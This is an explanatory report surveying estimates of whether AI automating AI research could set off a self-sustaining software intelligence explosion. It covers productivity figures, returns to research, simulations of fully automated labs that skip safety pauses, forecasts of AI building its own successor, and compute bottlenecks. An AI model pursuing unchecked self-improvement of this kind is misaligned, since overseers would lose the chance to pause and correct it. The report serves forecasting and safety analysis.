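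Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure, read literally, would require Anthropic to value its AI tools as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The author adds, in the rest of the title, that they would then expect advanced AI much sooner. The essay also calls for better estimates from companies.

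Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase in code still implies that Anthropic's researchers achieve more than twice as much. Some of his colleagues disagree. He starts from a standard economic formula for output, Y:

Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

Here c is the amount of code, o is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases 8-fold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. This factor is 2.83 if researchers spent half their time coding.

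Kwa's estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time on coding once it became fast, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by more than 8-fold to produce 8 times the code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up per hour would be enough. The two effects nearly cancel when code has grown about 8-fold.

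Other assumptions affect the estimate more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5. His value for β comes from asking people what seemed reasonable, and if researchers had spent only a third of their time on coding, the basic formula would give 2. The 8-fold figure also covers everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, including people who build products, so it may not describe researchers well.

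Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough rule that the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor becomes 2.83 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

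Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's lower one. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a report on the new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic wrote that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, the threshold in its safety policy. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that card, Claude models' combined benchmark scores had recently been rising 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the trend is taken to have changed. Anthropic attributed the gains to discoveries by its human researchers. Some early claims of large contributions from AI did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

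Later models were stronger, but evaluators still doubted that they could replace researchers. In June 2026 METR thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. METR was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 in the autumn, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

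### Small optimizations and deep methods

Most of the training improvements that AI systems are known to have found are small. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment with the training code for nanochat for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but that they were not groundbreaking research. Most adjusted existing settings. Some only changed the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, so any gain from them was luck.

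Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The speedrun partly supports this view, since most of its progress came from shallow and moderate changes. But the speedrun started with a transformer, and Hans Gundlach's team attributed most of the efficiency gains over a longer period to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. An AI that could only make small changes might therefore keep up with ordinary progress for a while but miss the largest gains.

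A method used to train large models can begin in a small experiment. Muon cut the speedrun's training time by 21 percent in October 2024, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. People discovered Muon, but AI systems may be getting closer to this kind of work. In tests before its release, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Rediscovery is easier than original research in one respect, because someone has already chosen a problem with a good answer.

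AI has already found deep algorithms outside machine learning. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated methods for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. These methods won't make language models much cheaper to train, because training consists mostly of multiplying matrices.

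Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be especially hard for agents because researchers can only find out whether a new training method helps a large model by training one, whereas a mathematical proof can show that a faster algorithm works.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic had human researchers and Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap the trained model closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed all the experiments. The agents' result did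 not carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

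## When improvement feeds on itself

Progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. One-off savings, such as the 1 percent that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time, do not have this effect. A better training method could, if it produces a more capable model that does more of the research and helps find a still better method. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

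### The simplest model of the loop

The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for research in general in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which in most of these studies covers all software progress. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

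The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. In the long run, efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. With the exponents above, r is 1.2.

While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then I rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). As efficiency improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

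Eth and Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and further doublings allow four, then eight. How fast progress continues depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

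| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 0.63 | Fades |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Holds steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 1.7 | Accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but in the bottom row the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Those times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can achieve. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall to zero, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

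Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think that a 30-fold gain may be close to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

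### Estimating the return to research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This takes very little data and works if both have grown steadily for a long time. But the estimate can be badly wrong, as Erdil and colleagues found with the chess program Stockfish.

Stockfish's developers keep unusually good records of each version's strength and of how many test games volunteers' computers run to check proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains in strength into equivalent gains in speed. By that measure, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while testing grew by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, which suggests strong acceleration. When the researchers fitted the full formula to 255 measurements, allowing for random jumps such as the arrival of a neural network in 2020,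 they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This more careful estimate suggests that progress would fade, though it can't rule out an r of 1.

For each of four other fields, they had only the average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. A single average can't determine the formula's constants, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it to those that fit.

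| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers, which test logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimization | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The intervals also depend on the formula being right and on the number of authors being a good measure of effort, and there is too little data to check either.

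Even plentiful data may not help if research inputs and output grow together. Erdil and colleagues also studied productivity in the whole US economy, using 66 yearly observations. The number of researchers had risen so closely in line with productivity that these observations were only about as useful as three independent ones for separating the two exponents. They could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect.

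The same problem affects AI, where staff, compute and efficiency have all grown very quickly. Erdil and colleagues say that researchers could easily overlook one input, the compute used for experiments. If growing compute helped people find better algorithms, dividing progress by the growth in staff alone overstates how much the added staff contributed.

### Adjusting the estimates for a fixed supply of chips

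Eth and Davidson took the computer vision figure of 1.4 as their main evidence. They also made a rougher estimate of r for algorithms in general, which came to 4 because the median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. They argued that better post-training and scaffolds could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities, which efficiency measurements miss, might double it again. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

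All of that progress happened while computers were getting faster. For a fixed supply of chips, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, which allows for anything from a clear slowdown to rapid acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
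| Add the benefit of more capable models, and not only more copies | 2.8 |
| Add post-training and scaffolds | 4 |
| Stop the growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove easy discoveries that came with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find before full automation, around 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 around their final figure and describe much of the analysis as guesswork. Their largest cut to r is for the scale of hardware, which Hans Gundlach's team studied with LSTMs and transformers. They base this cut on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months when researchers held performance fixed, as in the AlexNet study, and every 9 months by another method. They therefore multiply r by 9/16, or 0.56.

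The language-model experiments suggest a larger cut. Cunningham and colleagues summarize them as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, a ratio of 0.44 between the two growth rates. Replacing 0.56 with 0.44 in Davidson and Houlden's calculation lowers r from 1.2 to about 0.93, which turns gradual acceleration into a gradual slowdown.

### Measuring the whole loop

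The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that someone could measure. One is how much more capable a model becomes when algorithms improve, and the other is how much a more capable model adds to research. They express both as elasticities, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

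return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

The three terms multiply because each step acts on the result of the one before. Suppose that 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and that 1 percent more capability raises research effort by 0.3 percent. Then 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.6 percent to research effort. With a return to research of 1, that effort eventually produces another 0.6 percent of efficiency, which leads to another 0.36 percent. The product of the three terms is 0.6, so the additions keep shrinking and the loop dies out. If the product were above 1, each addition would be larger than the last.

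This condition can hold while people still do some AI research, as long as better models help them enough. It can also fail after full automation if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the numbers as well as they could. To calculate the return to research, they used the 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and assumed that research effort triples too, since staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives a return of ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

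They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of e, or 4.5 points when it doubles. They define capability as e raised to the power of the score, so the elasticity of capability with respect to compute is 6.5. They also assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

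The remaining term, the effect of capability on research effort, is the one with almost no evidence. The condition shows how large it would have to be:

1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The 4.5 points gained on the index from doubling efficiency would have to be enough to double research effort, so each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

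To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated, the gain per point is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent, which is well below the threshold. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 percent.

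The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and it came from a survey about Mythos Preview, not the model with the 16-point lead. Kwa's 2.5-fold estimate gives a gain of about 6 percent a point. The fourfold and 2.5-fold estimates both describe people's productivity, while research effort also includes compute. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute, the gain based on Kwa's estimate falls to about 3 percent a point.

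But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 10 points and doubled it again over the next 6, the gain would have risen from 7 percent per point to 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual gain per point has also been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress while companies keep hiring people and buying chips. With their numbers, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. If the elasticities stayed constant, the feedback would eventually make algorithmic progress 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as the outside inputs would alone. Progress would settle at that pace instead of accelerating forever, and it would fade if the outside inputs stopped growing.

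### How the credit for past gains decides the answer

The return to research depends on how much of past progress came from research rather than scale. The table below repeats the calculation with other rates of software progress, while research effort still triples every year and the elasticity of capability stays at 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues did not make these comparisons.

| Software progress per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
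|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, the small-scale rate | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5×, the frontier rate from the same experiments | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3×, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10×, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

(These are logarithmic percentages, as in the original calculation. The largest, 42, corresponds to an ordinary increase of about 52 percent.)

The estimated gain of 9 percent a point is above the threshold in the bottom row and far below it in the top row. It crosses the threshold when progress is about sevenfold a year, or about 19-fold with Kwa's lower estimate of productivity. Two groups that agree about how much AI helps researchers today could therefore still disagree about whether acceleration has begun.

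The tenfold rate doesn't show that it has. That rate includes all the improvement that extra compute for pretraining and post-training doesn't explain, and some of it probably came from using old methods at larger scale. If researchers' work accounts for only half of the doublings, it improved software by about 3.2-fold a year, and the threshold goes back up to about 15 percent.

Anson Ho makes a similar argument in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. Some analyses assumed that software improves threefold a year, and he thinks using tenfold instead should raise the return to research "several-fold". Dividing the exponential growth rates raises it by only a little more than a factor of two. Correcting for gains that depended on growing compute lowers it. After weighing both corrections, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before.

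Scale dependence also affects the estimate of 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues derived it from models that used more compute, so it applies to better algorithms only if halving the compute needed raises capability as much as doubling the compute used. At a fixed scale, a method that works best in huge training runs raises capability by less than that. If algorithmic gains raised capability half as much as equivalent increases in compute, the threshold would double from 15 to 31 percent. In the extreme min(A, T) × T model, the elasticity falls to zero once A exceeds T, and no amount of extra research would sustain the loop.

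The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how much of its research budget that represents. If total research effort were growing fourfold a year, with software progress still at threefold, the threshold would be 19 percent. But progress lags a sudden increase in effort, so dividing the two growth rates during such a jump would understate the return.

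### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at medicine, law or plumbing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy.

Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad abilities improve more slowly, if AI can check its own algorithms with quick experiments but still lacks the data to learn most other jobs. As an invented example, suppose successive doublings of efficiency take 4, 3 and 2.25 months and add 10, 7 and 4.9 points to the score on a test of broad abilities. Efficiency is accelerating, but the score rises by 2.5 points a month, then 2.3, then 2.2.

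Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming. The acceleration might spread to everything else if the AI discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples.

### Temporary spurts

Acceleration can also stop because AI improves only some of the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. As AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of that process, total compute falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to about 56, but it can never fall below 50. The first doubling cuts the total by a quarter, while the third cuts it by only a tenth. The acceleration ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

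A spurt also ends when an algorithm nears its limit, as GPU code does when it already uses half of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least in designing new networks. By that reasoning, AI would improve low-level code and scaffolds long before it found a successor to the transformer.

Reducing the compute needed to run models can create its own feedback loop. If AI systems that do research need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them without retraining the model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the main one, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. Davidson and Houlden estimate the return to research at between 1 and 2 when they count only reductions in the compute needed to run models.

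METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the agents' gains roughly leveled off as spending rose, suggests that this loop is currently weak.

### What happens after full automation

Davidson and Houlden simulated a company that automates all of its AI research while its supply of chips stays fixed. Thirty equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, so the company has 900 times as much research labor. The simulated company never pauses the work to check that it is safe.

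Davidson and Houlden assumed this change would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. An earlier survey of five researchers implied 10 or 28 times, depending on how the interviewer asked the question. A simple formula for research output gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

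In the simulation, r starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls steadily as software approaches its limit. They guessed at that limit by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. A common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10^28 operations to train, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, or four factors of ten, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Better data and a better learning algorithm than the brain's might add another 4 to 10 factors of ten. After also allowing for uncertainty about the human comparison, they put the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away, and they call the remaining uncertainty massive.

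The company made at least three years of ordinary AI progress within one year in 57 percent of the simulations, and at least ten years in 18 percent. The chance of ten years' progress was higher, at 32 percent, in a version where AI's contribution built up gradually before full automation, probably because that version also used a higher r and a more distant limit.

Most of the three-year result seems to come from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. An eightfold jump lasting a year would be more than enough, even with no acceleration afterward. Acceleration is also slow at first in their median case. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, partly because adding researchers in parallel has diminishing returns.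 Reaching ten years of progress is harder and usually requires both a high r and a distant limit.

The assumption that software supplied half of past progress matters as much as the initial jump. In the study of 809 models, software accounted for only 19 percent of the combined doublings between the leading models. At that share, three years of overall progress would require about 16 years of software progress, twice what the eightfold jump provides. If software improves tenfold a year and compute fourfold, software's share is 62 percent, and the same three years of overall progress would require five years of software progress.

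### Forecasts up to 2026

Forecasters have also put probabilities on automation and acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a panel that METR surveyed in August 2025. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Davidson and Houlden | At least 3 years of AI progress in one year, after full automation | About 60% |
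| August 2025 | Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years of AI progress in one year, after full automation | About 20% |
| August 2025 | METR's experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| August 2025 | METR's superforecasters | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| February 2026 | Ho, of Epoch AI | 100,000-fold software progress in one year, after full automation | About 15% |
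| May 2026 | Clark | An AI that could build its own successor without help, by the end of 2028 | 60% |

Clark's forecast is compatible with the much lower ones, because an AI could build its successor without making progress accelerate. The METR panel had to consider both whether automation would happen by 2029 and what effect it would have, while Davidson and Houlden assumed it would happen. The event the panel was forecasting could also happen without any feedback from AI, if companies bought chips much faster.

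Researchers still disagreed in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that software alone could compress years of progress into months or less, and argues that governments should urgently prepare. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that same month that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be getting stronger.

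The clearest disagreement is between Ho and the Forethought researchers. Davidson and Houlden treat three years of progress as a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and ten years as a ten-billion-fold increase. Ho's 100,000-fold event lies between the two, yet he gives it a lower probability than they give the ten-billion-fold increase. He expects automated researchers to run short of compute, though he doesn't doubt that they would be numerous and clever.

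## Whether research stalls without more compute for experiments

Ho expects automated researchers to run short of compute because they would still have to train models to test their ideas. Small tests use little compute but can mislead, as they would have about the transformer, so laboratories retest promising ideas at larger scales before committing to a final training run.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 units of compute for experiments, and a small test takes 1 unit and a large one 1,000. It can try 1,000 ideas at small scale and then test the best nine at large scale. If AI researchers gave it 100,000 ideas, testing them all at small scale would take ten times the compute it has. The extra ideas would help only if the researchers could tell in advance which to test, or learn as much from tests that use less compute.

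AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that experiments would become a bottleneck, but that AI labor could get much more out of the same compute. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. So far no leading company has had to manage with a fixed supply of compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

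### Where research compute goes

AI companies spend a small part of their research and development money on the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

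The total comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. Epoch AI doubled the research figure because OpenAI had spread that cost over several years. It estimated the cost of the final training runs from what outsiders know about each model, so the estimates are very uncertain. GPT-4.5 alone could have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, depending on the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per hour.

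Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares their spending with a third company's.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
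| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is high mainly because of its Hailuo video models, and without them it would be about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for results.

If OpenAI had skipped its final training runs, it would have had only about 11 percent more compute for other research. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips therefore can't run many more experiments by training fewer finished models.

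Companies with little compute can run fewer experiments by learning from the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But Anthropic reported that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Such companies' progress is therefore only weak evidence that a frontier laboratory, with nobody to copy, could manage with few experiments.

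### How much compute past innovations took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the operations in the experiments its inventors published.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
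| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop. Most of those nine are faster ways to do the same calculation, which engineers can check without training a model, though some checks briefly needed thousands of GPUs. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

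That conclusion is too optimistic for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Barnett's limits apply to each innovation separately, but the laboratory must divide its chips among all its experiments, including the failures that nobody publishes. He also leaves out most of the later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in large models. He acknowledges both gaps.

Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but Hans Gundlach's team credited 88 percent of past efficiency gains to two of them, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The transformer took little compute to develop, while the Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much. Recent innovations have also required a lot of compute, with seven of the eight from 2024 taking more than 6 × 10^22 operations each.

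Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, so the experiments shrank by more than a third each year relative to those runs. This is some evidence that experiments don't have to grow as fast as frontier models, but it isn't strong, because researchers may have used whatever compute they had rather than what they needed.

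### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labor, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can raise Y.

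If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labor grows without limit, and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), a ρ of −1 gives a limit of 0.5^(−1), or 2, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace. A ρ of −0.2 gives a limit of 0.5^(−5), or 32.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
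| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7× | 4× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 30× | None |

The 900-fold increase in labor comes from Davidson and Houlden's simulation of a fully automated company. At that point, the pace with a ρ of −0.2 is still a third of the pace with a ρ of 0, even though only the negative ρ imposes a ceiling. Small differences in ρ matter much more later, when there is far more labor.

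The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 with a weight of a half, 7.6 with two thirds, and 243 with one third.

Once research effort reaches its ceiling and extra labor no longer adds to it, progress slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that limited compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion. Its example was a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI thought acceleration would then stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100.

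### Estimating the ceiling from laboratories' choices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They combined the production function with a growth model like the one in the previous section. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, the condition for runaway growth depends on σ.

| σ | What runaway growth requires |
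|---|---|
| Above 1 | A return to research, r, above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labor's weight, 1 − α, above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate σ, they studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case

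ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

where K/H is research compute per employee, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff. If a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it doesn't change the mix at all, σ is 0.

With research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labor and compute would replace each other easily, and limited compute would not put a ceiling on progress. They also tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers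 achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

The results are opposite because compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to staff. Companies devoted a larger share of their spending to compute, as one would expect if cheaper compute could replace labor. But if labor could replace the more expensive near-frontier experiments, companies should have shifted their spending toward staff, and they shifted it toward compute instead.

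| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, which would make labor and compute complements in both versions. With equal weights, the ceiling would still be over 300.

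The near-frontier result is weaker than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes. Their equation for this version also adjusts for training compute, and because research compute is a fixed fraction of that, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of σ is near zero mostly because headcount, at a given level of training compute, did not vary with relative prices.

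The ratio of one third is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but one that changed over time could affect it a great deal. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

Other parts of the data are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings or salary websites. The model treats all workers as equally capable, so it can't predict the effect of smarter or faster researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would replace many of these guesses.

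*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data available that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it finds mixed evidence on whether they must. Some forecasters assume an answer. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which rules out an explosion from software alone, while Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model.

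### Getting more from the same chips

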